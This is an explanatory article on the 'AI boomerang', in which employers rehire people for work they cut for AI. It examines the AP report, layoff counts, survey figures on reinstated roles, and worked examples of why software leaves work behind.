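# Companies rehiring workers they laid off for AI

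## What the Associated Press reported

Some employers that cut jobs because of artificial intelligence have since hired people to do the same work again. The Associated Press (AP) described this pattern, nicknamed the "AI boomerang", on 29 October 2026. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Cathy Bussewitz (2026) gave no figure, writing that how common the reversals are "is hard to know" but that they happen often enough to have earned a nickname and the status of a trend. In the version that the Utah news outlet KSL posted under the same title that afternoon, the corresponding sentence calls the frequency "unclear" and mentions the nickname but not a trend.

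Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, a British company that develops employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies do not always announce when they reverse these layoffs. She said shareholders may have liked the cuts, and managers then have to admit "quietly, with their tail between their legs" that they were not ready. If Beaumont is right, there are more cases than the public ones, but outsiders cannot tell how many more.

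The article, which AP ran in Be Well, its series on wellness, fitness, diet and mental health, gives advice to workers whose old employers have just contacted them. Bussewitz establishes that reversals happen, then covers the skills a returning worker should stress, the risks of going back and the terms to ask for. Four outside experts provide the explanations and advice, and the article includes no worker who got such an offer. It is decent evidence that reversals occur, with some informed opinion about why, but it doesn't show how often they occur, and Bussewitz doesn't claim that it does.

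Of the five employers named in the story, only two are rehirers. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short. The story mentions Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger only as recent examples of companies announcing AI-related cuts, and Bussewitz reports no reversal at any of them.

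Some of the companies that made those "AI-related" cuts eliminated jobs they considered redundant, while others cut jobs to free up money for building and deploying AI. Both kinds are AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI was the real cause. The difference matters when a company refills the job. If it dismissed an accountant to help pay for data centres, no software took over the accounts, so hiring a new accountant a year later is better evidence about the company's budget than about whether software can do the job.

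Most of the reversals Bussewitz describes begin with an anticipatory cut, in which an employer cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work, before anyone has shown that AI can. After the staff have left, the companies discover that their models and agents "don't perform as well as expected".

### The older boomerang

The term "boomerang employee" was in use long before companies began rehiring workers they had laid off for AI. It means anyone who returns to a former employer after leaving for any reason, such as a resignation, a job at a competitor or a layoff. Fortune (2023) reported that companies such as Meta and Salesforce were trying to hire the same kinds of workers they had just cut, in a year when technology firms had laid off nearly 245,000 people. A shift in the job market led to the new hiring. In a Glassdoor poll of 6,000 professionals, 58% said they would never go back to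 a company that had laid them off.

The advice column also has a precedent. In November 2022 Elon Musk laid off around half of Twitter's staff within ten days of taking over, and reportedly tried to get some of them back almost immediately. IT Brew's *Is this risk management?* (2022) asked a Chicago recruiter what people in that position should remember, and the first of the four answers was to judge their own tolerance for risk. AI played no part in this case, so employers can evidently cut too fast and regret it for other reasons. Some of the reversals now attributed to AI would probably have happened anyway.

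The word "boomerang" gradually became associated with AI. Axios, in *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), reported a "layoff boomerang" in the workplace platform Visier's data on 2.4 million employees. Visier researcher Andrea Derler called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". By June 2026 the full phrase had appeared in a headline, TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). AP therefore spread a nickname that had already been in use for months.

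### Four kinds of reversal

"Rehiring" can mean several quite different things. Take an invented insurer that employs a woman to settle disputed claims and whose managers decide that a chatbot will do her job. Any of these might happen next:

- The insurer lays her off, and six months later a manager phones and offers her the job back. This is a recall, an offer to the same person who lost the job. It is a recall even if she turns it down.
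- The insurer lays her off, advertises her old post in the spring and hires a stranger. The job exists again, and she is still looking for one.
- The insurer never reopens the post. It takes on a "conversation quality specialist", or a contractor in Manila, who spends the day settling the claims that the chatbot cannot.
- The insurer announces that her job will end in March. The trial of the chatbot goes badly in February, the managers drop the plan, and in April she is at her desk.

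A reinstated role is a job that an employer eliminated and later filled again, whether with the former holder or someone new. The nickname "AI boomerang" covers recalls, refilled posts, and similar work under a new title or offshore, since in each case an employer cuts jobs because of AI and later hires people for that work. It doesn't cover planned job cuts that an employer dropped, because nobody left.

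Only the phone call and the dropped plan are good news for the claims handler. But the refilled post is nearly as informative as the phone call about whether AI could do her job, because in both cases the insurer found that it still needed a person. The specialist and the contractor are harder to interpret. They may be doing her old job under another name, or a smaller job that exists only because the chatbot does the rest, and a contractor abroad may simply be cheaper than she was.

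The named cases in the AP story do not show companies recalling workers, although Bussewitz writes that companies "end up rehiring laid-off workers to fill eliminated positions". Klarna "began recruiting" customer service staff, who may or may not have worked there before. Ford "hired or promoted" engineers, and those it promoted already worked there. The staffing firm Robert Half, the story's other main source on hiring, reported that managers had hired for the "same or similar" work, which could mean refilling the old post or creating one with a new title. No employer named in the story is on record as having called back a particular worker it had replaced with AI. The story has the least evidence for the kind of reversal its headline describes, in which a company "wants you back".

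The article's account of people asked back after being replaced comes from Beaumont, who described what they ask for. SHL calls their experience "AI rebounding". SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) explains the term as a company replacing a person with software and then asking the person to return. It is narrower than "AI boomerang" because it covers only recalls. Bussewitz does not use "AI rebounding", but SHL published a survey of workers under that name on the day the article appeared, 29 October. The timing suggests that SHL's publicity helped prompt the story, though Bussewitz cites no figures from the survey.

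### How the story changed as it spread

The AP published its story on 29 October. Accounts that date it to 1 November took the date from outlets that relayed it. Several Russian and Ukrainian sites published summaries that Sunday, and most of them make slightly stronger claims than the original.

Bussewitz wrote that AI job cuts are "occasionally" followed by rehiring. Lenta.ru's *Увольнения из-за нейросетей назвали причиной ИИ-бумеранга* (2026), a Russian summary with Ford as its only example, changes this to *зачастую*, "often". The headline of KP.UA's Ukrainian article, *Компанії по всьому світу дедалі частіше повертають людей, який звільнили через ШІ*, says companies around the world are bringing people back "more and more often", but AP gave no data showing growth. The article names Klarna and Ford, as AP did. Life.ru's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), whose headline begins with the Russian for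 "AI boomerang", describes all the rehiring as firms inviting people back to their former posts, and names no firm that did so. It also wrongly identifies Bill Driscoll, a senior district president at Robert Half, as the head of the company.

AP does not report that Amazon or Alphabet took workers back, though some later coverage counts them among the companies that did. None of these three summaries added them either. Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), a follow-up article published a week later, on 8 November, did. The Russian business daily's subheading lists "Amazon, Ford, Alphabet" and other brands that changed their minds.

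Earlier reports had named some companies. In March The Washington Times (2026) reported that Alphabet's Google had added workers in "redefined roles" to help steer its AI services, and that IBM, Salesforce and Meta had done the same. The numbers were undisclosed, and a redefined role is at best similar work under a new title. However, *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026), a July paper based on company case studies, said that Amazon, Salesforce and Shopify "have not publicly demonstrated comparable reversals". The two accounts of Salesforce can both be true, since hiring an unknown number of people into redefined roles does not publicly demonstrate a reversal.

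### The firms behind the quotations

Three of AP's four experts work for companies with something to sell to employers in this situation. Gartner, a fourth such company, is not in AP's text but appears in much of the other coverage. All four companies stand to gain if employers conclude that replacing people with AI is harder than it looks. That does not make them wrong, and they talk to more employers than most people do.

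SHL sells tests and other tools for assessing staff and job applicants. Its white paper on AI in assessment addresses personnel managers who struggle to predict hiring needs and to identify the talent they already have. Beaumont's diagnosis of AI rebounding closely matches what SHL sells. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, quotes Beaumont as saying the trouble starts when managers hand a job to software without having "genuinely assessed" what the person doing it can do.

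Driscoll told Bussewitz that AI "just can't replicate" critical thinking, collaboration, creativity and institutional knowledge, meaning what experienced staff know about how their organisation works that nobody has written down. This message suits Robert Half's business, since the firm places staff with employers and earns money when they hire. The firm also has a survey to support it. Hong reports that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. A commentary in Fortune (2026), citing an April study by Robert Half, says that three in ten employers cut positions after bringing in AI and then restored them. As worded, that is a far larger claim, because it covers all employers, including the many that never cut a job for AI.

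Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to companies, and a company that fears an expensive mistake has a reason to buy. According to the careers site CareerHack, Gartner forecast in February 2026 that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar functions under different job titles. The forecast does not count rehiring that has already happened, and it does not concern companies recalling the workers they laid off.

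Forrester analyst Betsy Summers told Bussewitz that employers overlook the "invisible work" that people do beyond their job descriptions, such as sensing a colleague's mood or holding a team together. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes executives who see AI as "the perfect justification" for cuts they already had in mind. Forrester's *AI Helped IKEA Create €1.3 Billion In New Revenue* presents IKEA, which retrained staff and moved them into a design advice service, as the example to follow, and Klarna and Ford as warnings. It says that Ford "rehired" more than 300 engineers and calls them "returning experts." AP's wording, "hired or promoted," does not imply that the engineers had left Ford and come back, which makes Ford a less clear warning for Forrester's clients.

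The remaining expert, Brooks Holtom, is a management professor at Georgetown University and has no obvious product to sell. His explanation is nonetheless close to the others'. He said organisations spend too little time working out what their people do before they automate the work. His example was customer service, where chatbots often have to escalate a complaint, which means passing it to a worker who can judge how serious it is. An employer that has laid off everyone who could handle escalated complaints will need to find workers who can.

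## How employers decide to cut jobs for AI

News reports use "AI layoff" for three different decisions. Some employers cut jobs after managers have watched the software do the work for some months without a backlog building up. Others make an anticipatory cut, laying off staff before the software can do their work because they expect it to improve enough. Still others cut jobs to free up salary money to spend on AI.

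The need for money is easy to see at the largest technology companies. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts companies' AI-related capital spending for 2026 at more than $1 trillion worldwide. It also quotes Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Challenger said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves.

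Most other employers spend too little on AI to need mass layoffs to pay for it. Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American firms for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The median firm with 500 or more workers expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm expected to spend $12,500. However, about 30% of the large firms planned to spend over $1 million, and some of those may have had to choose between salaries and software.

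Cutting staff to pay for AI can also undermine the investment. Researchers who analysed millions of job-satisfaction reviews alongside company accounts and layoff announcements called it self-defeating in an August commentary in Fortune (2026). They found that layoffs turn the remaining employees against AI and that employees' feelings about AI are among the strongest predictors of whether using it makes a firm more productive.

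### Cutting before the savings arrive

In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), Nita Chhinzer, who teaches leadership and management at the University of Guelph in Canada, says the AI layoffs are probably one of the first times employers have made "proactive cuts where the financial savings hadn't happened yet". Technology companies made optimistic predictions about how fast AI would spread, and vendors promised production increases of 20% to 30%. Chhinzer says those promises didn't account for the people still needed to check the output and keep projects moving. Companies noticed only later that the tools were also expensive.

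An employer that cuts jobs based on a predicted productivity gain may have to rehire even if the software helps, because the gain may be smaller than predicted. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 100 claims handlers who each settle ten claims a day. A vendor promises that its software will raise each handler's output by 30%, so the insurer keeps 77 handlers and lays off 23. The software raises output by only 10%, so the remaining handlers settle 847 claims a day instead of the required 1,000, and the backlog grows by about 150 claims a day. The insurer needs 91 handlers to keep up, so it has to hire 14 people, well over half the number it laid off.

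An employer that waits until the software has taken over the work sees the 10% before anyone leaves. It can still misjudge, for instance if the trial covered mostly easy claims, but probably by less. An employer that cuts jobs to free up money may have decided that it can do without some of the work, and can leave it undone for years. The insurer in the example needs every claim settled, and it cut jobs based on predictions about what the software can do, when it will be ready and what it will cost. If any of those predictions is wrong, it needs people again after they have left. Anticipatory cuts are therefore the most likely to end in rehiring, though this is inferred from how the decisions work, not from measured rehiring rates.

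Like Summers and Holtom, Chhinzer thinks managers know too little about the jobs they are cutting. She estimates that about half of job performance falls outside the tasks in the job description. Performance appraisals do not help much either, because managers routinely inflate them, so nobody can tell from them which people the team depends on.

Some employers consider deep cuts for AI and then decide against them. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May 2026. According to Reuters, as cited by Canadian HR Reporter, the company had explored far deeper cuts, on the idea that AI would take over much of its employees' daily work, but did not go through with them.

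Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, head of the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries to measure how many employers cut jobs before putting AI to use. According to HRTech Cube's *Study*, only 2% of organisations had made large headcount cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation. It quotes the survey report as saying such reductions were "thirty times" those from actual implementation.

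The "thirty" looks like 60% divided by 2%. If so, it is a ratio of companies, not jobs, and it compares companies that made cuts of any size with only those that made large cuts, so the real ratio is probably lower. Even so, a striking number of executives reported cutting jobs based on a forecast.

Finance chiefs also have doubts. John Graham of Duke University, who worked on the survey of 734 executives, described the productivity they see today as more of a wish than a realised fact, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger gains than those calculated from their firms' revenue and employment. They think the difference probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that revenue doesn't yet capture. An employer that cut jobs early may therefore still need people in the meantime, even if the decision eventually proves right.

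### How the layoff counts are made

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the job cuts US employers announce by the reason the employer gives. Employers first cited AI in 2023. Hong reports that they cited it for 121,401 cuts from January through October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. November added 20,992. That brought the year's total to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Challenger's latest report.

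In the first eleven months of 2025, AI's share of job cuts was about 5%. That year's total was unusually large because it included 293,753 cuts that employers attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025). Without those cuts, AI's share would have been about 6%, so the rise in 2026 is still steep.

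The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings are too large to reflect changes in AI's ability to do people's jobs. The count depends on which large companies announce cuts that month, and a single company's plan can make up most of a month's total.

The AI job cuts counted for November 2026 probably include a plan that will take years to carry out. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CFi.CN says it will do this through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, more than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. Much of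 the month's AI total may therefore consist of jobs that people will go on doing for years. Those jobs will stay in the 2026 figures even if the company later drops the plan.

The count also overstates AI's role because it relies on what employers say. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count is "not an independent measure of what drove each cut". The count also combines all three decisions, so a job cut to pay for data centres counts the same as a job that software has taken over.

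The total can also change with companies' willingness to attribute job cuts to AI. SmarterX's *2026 State of AI for Business Report* (2026) describes companies that a year earlier had used office-attendance rules and natural attrition to hide AI-related reductions and avoid bad publicity. By 2026 the payments company Block was naming AI as its reason for cutting nearly 4,000 employees, close to half its workforce, and the software maker Atlassian attributed about 1,600 cuts to preparing for the AI era. Some of the growth since 2025 may reflect greater candour, or a new habit of citing AI, rather than more replacement of workers.

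In a similar count, Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put AI-attributed layoffs at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, they include a cut only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. That leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers never post, and teams that shrink as people leave. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, adds that the bank has not shown how it counts.

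Challenger's running total to the same month is about 193,000, and the two October figures are almost identical. The bank and Challenger presumably use many of the same announcements, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI caused the layoffs. Both also count only departures, so a cut stays in the total even if the employer later refills the job.

The number of jobs these counts miss is harder to estimate. Baslandze and colleagues calculated from executives' answers that AI would reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce but more than three times what Challenger had counted by the end of November. Part of the difference must be hiring that never happened, since layoff counts don't include it. Executives may also expect larger reductions than they go on to make.

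### Expected cuts and actual cuts

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), compares the headcount cuts that respondents expected from AI with those they later reported. The comparison covers only people whose organisations regularly use AI. In the summer of 2025, 32% of 1,753 respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. In May and June 2026, 14% of 1,521 respondents said that it had contributed to a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The two samples were mostly different people, but the answers of the 552 respondents who took part both times showed the same pattern.

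Most of the reported reductions were modest. A little over half were between 3% and 10% of staff, and only about 2% of all respondents said their organisation had lost more than a fifth of its staff because of AI.

In 2026, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount over the coming year, up from 32% the year before, even though fewer had reported reductions than had expected them. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected at least some reduction within two years. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told CIO Dive that expected reductions have exceeded actual ones before. If the 39% shrinks in the same proportion as last year's 32%, about 17% will report reductions in 2027. That estimate relies on only one year's shortfall, however,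 and better AI could close the gap.

Most of McKinsey's gap probably comes from employers that expected to cut jobs but didn't, and so have nobody to rehire. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how many employers cut too early. It does show that managers' forecasts about AI and headcount were poor in 2025, which is a problem for employers that had already acted on them.

McKinsey's 14% is also far below Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% and the 80% found in a Gartner survey. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of the companies in the Gartner survey, all with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, had reduced their workforce. The three surveys asked different questions. McKinsey asked about AI's effect on an organisation's total headcount, so a company that closed a support desk and hired as many salespeople would report no reduction. Davenport and Srinivasan asked senior executives about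 cuts in anticipation of AI, while Gartner asked about reductions after automation projects. Gartner also surveyed only very large companies, and Baslandze and colleagues found that executives at large firms expected AI to lower employment, while smaller firms expected a slight increase.

### Whether AI is the real reason

Many people suspect that companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting, and some managers say their own companies do this. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) summarises a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by the job-search company Resume.org. Nearly six in ten said their company presents layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because people respond better to that than to an admission of financial constraints. This group includes 17% who agreed outright and 42% who chose "somewhat", which could describe a company that has several honest reasons and mentions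 the most flattering one first. Only 9% of those polled said AI had fully replaced certain roles.

A company looks more modern and healthier if it blames job cuts on AI rather than falling sales. Politics may also be a motive. A commentator in The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* called AI a "politically safer" explanation than President Trump's tariff policy. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner, told ITPro in *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* that many chief executives use layoffs to demonstrate quick returns on AI. CIO (2026) reports that in Gartner's survey, companies with strong returns from automation had cut staff at about the same rate as companies with weak or negative returns. If software had generally taken over the work of the people who left, one would expect the companies that cut staff to be doing better.

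Large companies were also shrinking on a scale that AI can't account for. De Lima, Johnston and Malin of S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in an index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year before. In a separate survey, the share of businesses that said AI had reduced their workforce was only 5 percentage points higher than the share that said AI had increased it. In another S&P survey, only 24% of respondents said that reducing headcount was an aim of their AI projects.

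However, there is good evidence, independent of company press releases, that some people lose jobs, or at least the chance of one, because of AI. Goldman's economists see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Lichtenberg reports that, across the industries they track, higher AI use has a statistically significant association with slower payroll growth outside manufacturing and with higher unemployment. Faisal cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

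The finance executives' answers support the same conclusion. When asked which roles AI would replace, 44% described at least some replacement and 50% said there would be none. Executives answering a survey for academic economists have little reason to impress shareholders, so the 44% is hard to dismiss as public relations.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she did not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data. That is compatible with Goldman's August research, which found effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Much of the damage also seems to fall on people whom employers never hire, who don't appear in layoff announcements. AI can therefore hold down employment in an occupation and still be a poor explanation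 for a particular company's layoffs.

A layoff can have more than one cause. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. A company may cut jobs when sales fall and choose whom to lay off based on what it hopes the software can do. It can then truthfully attribute the layoffs to either AI or the economy. On balance, AI seems to be a real cause of lost work in a few occupations, but an employer's claim that AI caused a particular layoff is weak evidence that it did.

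Suppose a retailer lays off forty buyers in a bad year, blames AI, and hires thirty when sales recover. From outside this looks like an AI boomerang, but the new hiring is no evidence that the software failed, as with the accountant dismissed to help pay for data centres. Such cases may be fairly common. Hong reports that among hiring managers in Robert Half's July survey who had reinstated roles cut because of AI, 39% cited increased business demand. Managers could give several reasons, and some of those employers surely had trouble with the AI as well, but demand can rise whether or not the software works well.

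An employer that never rehires may have stopped doing the work or left it to the remaining staff, so the absence of rehiring does not prove that AI can do the job.

Outsiders can use Magrini's advice to employers to tell the cases apart. She advises companies to name the problem they hope AI will solve, define success, and test the software against the way people do the work now. An insurer that did this before a layoff would know how many claims its software settled and how many it got wrong. If it later hired more handlers, it could use those figures to explain why, which an employer without them could not do.

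## Why some of the work comes back to people

Software can do most of an insurance claims handler's tasks and still be unable to do her job. Managers who list her tasks will probably write that she reads the claim, checks it against the policy, approves or refuses it, and writes to the customer. That describes an ordinary claim well enough, but they may not think to list the claim for which the policy contradicts itself, the customer who has already rung five times, or the garage owner whose bills she has learned to query.

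*Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* blames the early over-cutting on employers that set out to automate whole jobs rather than individual tasks. The paper draws on models by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over some of people's tasks while new tasks appear that need people to work alongside the machines. An employer that counts only the tasks machines take over will cut too many jobs.

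### What the software leaves behind

Software usually takes over frequent tasks first, because they have many past examples and are covered by written rules. The exceptions that remain can be expensive to get wrong. One mishandled death claim may cost an insurer more than it saved by automating hundreds of address changes. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* argues that firms which judged success by the share of cases automated reduced the cost of the average case but let the risk from rare cases grow.

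The paper's example of a dispute over exceptions comes from Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. In mid-2026, after moving to more heavily automated review software, the hospital gave layoff notices to a dozen nurses who read patients' charts and argue insurance appeals. Their union filed a grievance and said the software will get the complicated cases wrong. Montefiore disputes the union's account and had reversed nothing by July. The union's claim is still a prediction, and the example doesn't show that the software has mishandled a case.

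Someone also has to check the AI's output. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* calls this part of an "AI tax", along with the time people spend learning the tools and fitting them into their work. The staffing firm surveyed 1,005 Canadian workers, and those using generative AI spent 33% of their time on a task checking accuracy and refining the result, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Some of that is ordinary work, since people also polish what they write themselves. But managers who ignore it will overestimate how much time AI saves. If a report that used to take an hour now takes twenty minutes to draft and ten to check, the saving is half, not the two-thirds a manager would get by timing only the drafting.

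AI may save workers time without making any of their jobs unnecessary. *The AI hiring paradox* says gains are visible in single tasks but harder to demonstrate across whole roles. If ten accountants each save half an hour a day, they save five hours in total, but none of them has become redundant. The employer can lay one off only if it can rearrange the work so that the other nine absorb hers.

Relationships with customers and colleagues are harder still to put on a task list. The "invisible work" that Forrester's Betsy Summers described to Bussewitz also includes impromptu meetings and the extra effort people make when they feel motivated. She said employers are "frequently mistaken" when they remove the people doing this work and expect AI agents to deliver exactly the same results. Her claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody measured the invisible work before the layoff. If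 a team does worse afterwards, that may instead be because the layoff frightened the people who stayed.

Brooks Holtom's explanation, that employers automate work before they understand it, is easier to check. Other experts' comments in the AP story support it. They say companies do not always document their procedures well, even for data processing and bookkeeping. For example, a bookkeeper might hold back one supplier's December invoice every year because she knows a corrected one will follow in January. If the manual says to pay invoices within ten days, software that follows it will pay the wrong amount.

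A better model would not necessarily fix this. It might find the habit in old emails, or ask someone, but the person who knew may have been laid off. A trial that ran from March to May wouldn't have caught the problem. Similarly, Nicole Gorton, a director at Robert Half, said in Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) that some gaps appear only once the tools are part of daily operations.

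Some employers report losing knowledge in this way, though most respondents to one survey did not. In the survey, by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, 32.9% of human resources professionals said they had lost critical skills and expertise after AI-driven layoffs, and 28.1% said the remaining staff lacked the skills to fill the gap, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*.

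Holtom also thinks some cases need a kind of judgement that is hard to write down. He says a good customer service worker is creative "but staying in the guardrail". She might waive a late fee for a customer who missed a payment the week of her husband's funeral, but refuse the next caller who asks. A company can tell its chatbot never to waive fees, let it decide and accept some mistakes, or have it pass such calls to a person. Many choose the last option and then need enough people to take the calls.

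### An enquiry desk, worked through

The number of people needed can be surprisingly large. In an invented example, a desk handles 1,000 enquiries a day at an average of 6 minutes each, or 6,000 minutes of work. Its 20 employees each spend 300 minutes a day on enquiries. After installing an AI system that closes 800 of the enquiries, the company lays off 80% of the staff. The remaining four people have 1,200 minutes a day between them.

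The 200 enquiries the system escalates are the hard ones, and take staff 12 minutes each. Of the 800 it closes, 40 come back because the answer was wrong or incomplete, and these also take 12 minutes each. Staff review another 80 closed cases, at 3 minutes each, to catch errors.

| Work left for staff | Cases a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 200 | 12 | 2,400 |
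| "Closed" cases that come back | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Reviews of closed cases | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Total | | | 3,120 |

That is 52% of the old workload, and it needs 11 people. The company has four left after laying off 16, so it has to hire seven.

The company counted enquiries when it should have counted minutes. The 200 hard cases had always taken 12 minutes each, which means the 800 easy ones took only 4.5. The easy ones were therefore 80% of the enquiries but 60% of the work, and returned cases and reviews used up 12 of those 60 percentage points. The system itself worked fairly well, saving 2,880 minutes a day. If the company had laid off nine people instead of sixteen, the desk would have coped.

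The larger cut would not have worked even if the escalated cases had been easier. At 6 minutes each, those cases would still have filled all 1,200 minutes that the four remaining people had, leaving no time for returned cases or reviews.

The cut could have lasted if the system had closed more enquiries. Suppose that 5% of closed cases still come back, staff still review 10% of them, and every hard case still takes 12 minutes. If the system closes 900 of the 1,000 enquiries, 2,010 minutes of work remain, which requires seven people. Four people can keep up only if it closes about 973. The real threshold would probably be higher, because the last few dozen enquiries would be the hardest and take longer than 12 minutes each.

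A system that closes 80% of enquiries today might close 97% after a few updates, and then the four people would be enough. Until then, the desk's backlog grows by 1,920 minutes of work every working day, or 160 hard cases, and most companies can't leave that many customers waiting.

The number of cases that come back is the figure managers are most likely to get wrong, because a chatbot's own records may count those cases as closed. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia found calls rose after it introduced a voice bot. The paper gives no count of repeat calls, but a manager planning from the bot's closure rate would have expected the staff's workload to fall.

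### What Robert Half asked and found

The most quoted figures on why employers bring roles back come from Robert Half, which found that 32% of US hiring managers with AI-related cuts later reinstated roles. The figures are almost certainly from the survey in Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026), for which an independent research firm questioned more than 2,000 US hiring managers in April 2026. The commentary in Fortune also dates the finding to April. Hong calls it a July survey, but the Pittsburgh television station WPXI reported the 32% on 25 June in *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026).

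Robert Half has described the group behind the percentage in more than one way. Its *Navigating the AI era* refers to those who eliminated positions "after implementing AI", while an August press release, ResponseSource's *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?*, refers to managers who eliminated a role "primarily because of AI". A company that bought an AI tool in January and closed a department in June because sales had collapsed belongs only in the first group.

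*The AI hiring paradox* goes further and states that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back. The Fortune commentary's inflated version therefore matches Robert Half's own wording, but that wording is hard to reconcile with the 32%. If 30% of all employers had cut and refilled roles, and they made up 32% of the employers that cut roles, then more than 90% of employers must have cut roles after adopting AI. That is far above McKinsey's 14% and even above Gartner's 80%, so the narrower base of employers that cut roles is much more believable.

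The precision of the 32% depends on the number of managers in that narrower group, which the press release does not give. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way if 500 of the 2,000 had eliminated positions, and about 9 if only 100 had.

Robert Half found almost the same share in Canada, where 34% of hiring managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI had since restored those positions or added very similar ones. The two-point difference between the countries is small enough that it could be due to chance. The Canadian survey covered 1,365 managers in finance and accounting, technology, marketing and creative work, law, administrative and customer support, and human resources. These are all office jobs of the kind Robert Half fills, so the result is weak evidence about factories or shops.

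HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports a survey by the workforce-planning company Orgvue, in which 32% of organisations that had cut jobs expecting AI savings later rehired because the technology could not fully replace the work. This 32% is easy to confuse with Robert Half's, but it covers only rehiring for that reason, whereas Robert Half counted roles that came back for any reason and then asked managers why.

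### The reasons managers gave

Hong reports the four leading reasons in the United States, and TechSpot adds a fifth. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists eight for Canada.

| Reason for reinstating the role | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Needed institutional knowledge or context AI could not replace | 40% | 36% |
| Involved relationship management | 39% | 37% |
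| Business demand increased | 39% | 38% |
| AI needed more oversight and quality control than expected | 38% | 38% |
| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% | 35% |
| Teams did not fully or consistently adopt the tools | – | 37% |
| Risk or compliance concerns without a human in the role | – | 35% |
| Burnout or strain among remaining staff | – | 33% |

These percentages cover only the managers who had reinstated roles by the time of the survey, about a third of those who had cut them. So in the United States, about 13% of the managers who had eliminated positions brought some back at least partly because AI lacked institutional knowledge.

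The order of the reasons means very little, because in Canada only five percentage points separate the most common from the least common. The eight shares add up to 289%, so the average manager chose nearly three reasons. Several things may have gone wrong at once, as at the invented enquiry desk, where hard cases, returned cases and reviews all add to the load. The published figures also fit another explanation, that managers looked at a list of sensible reasons and ticked the ones that sounded right.

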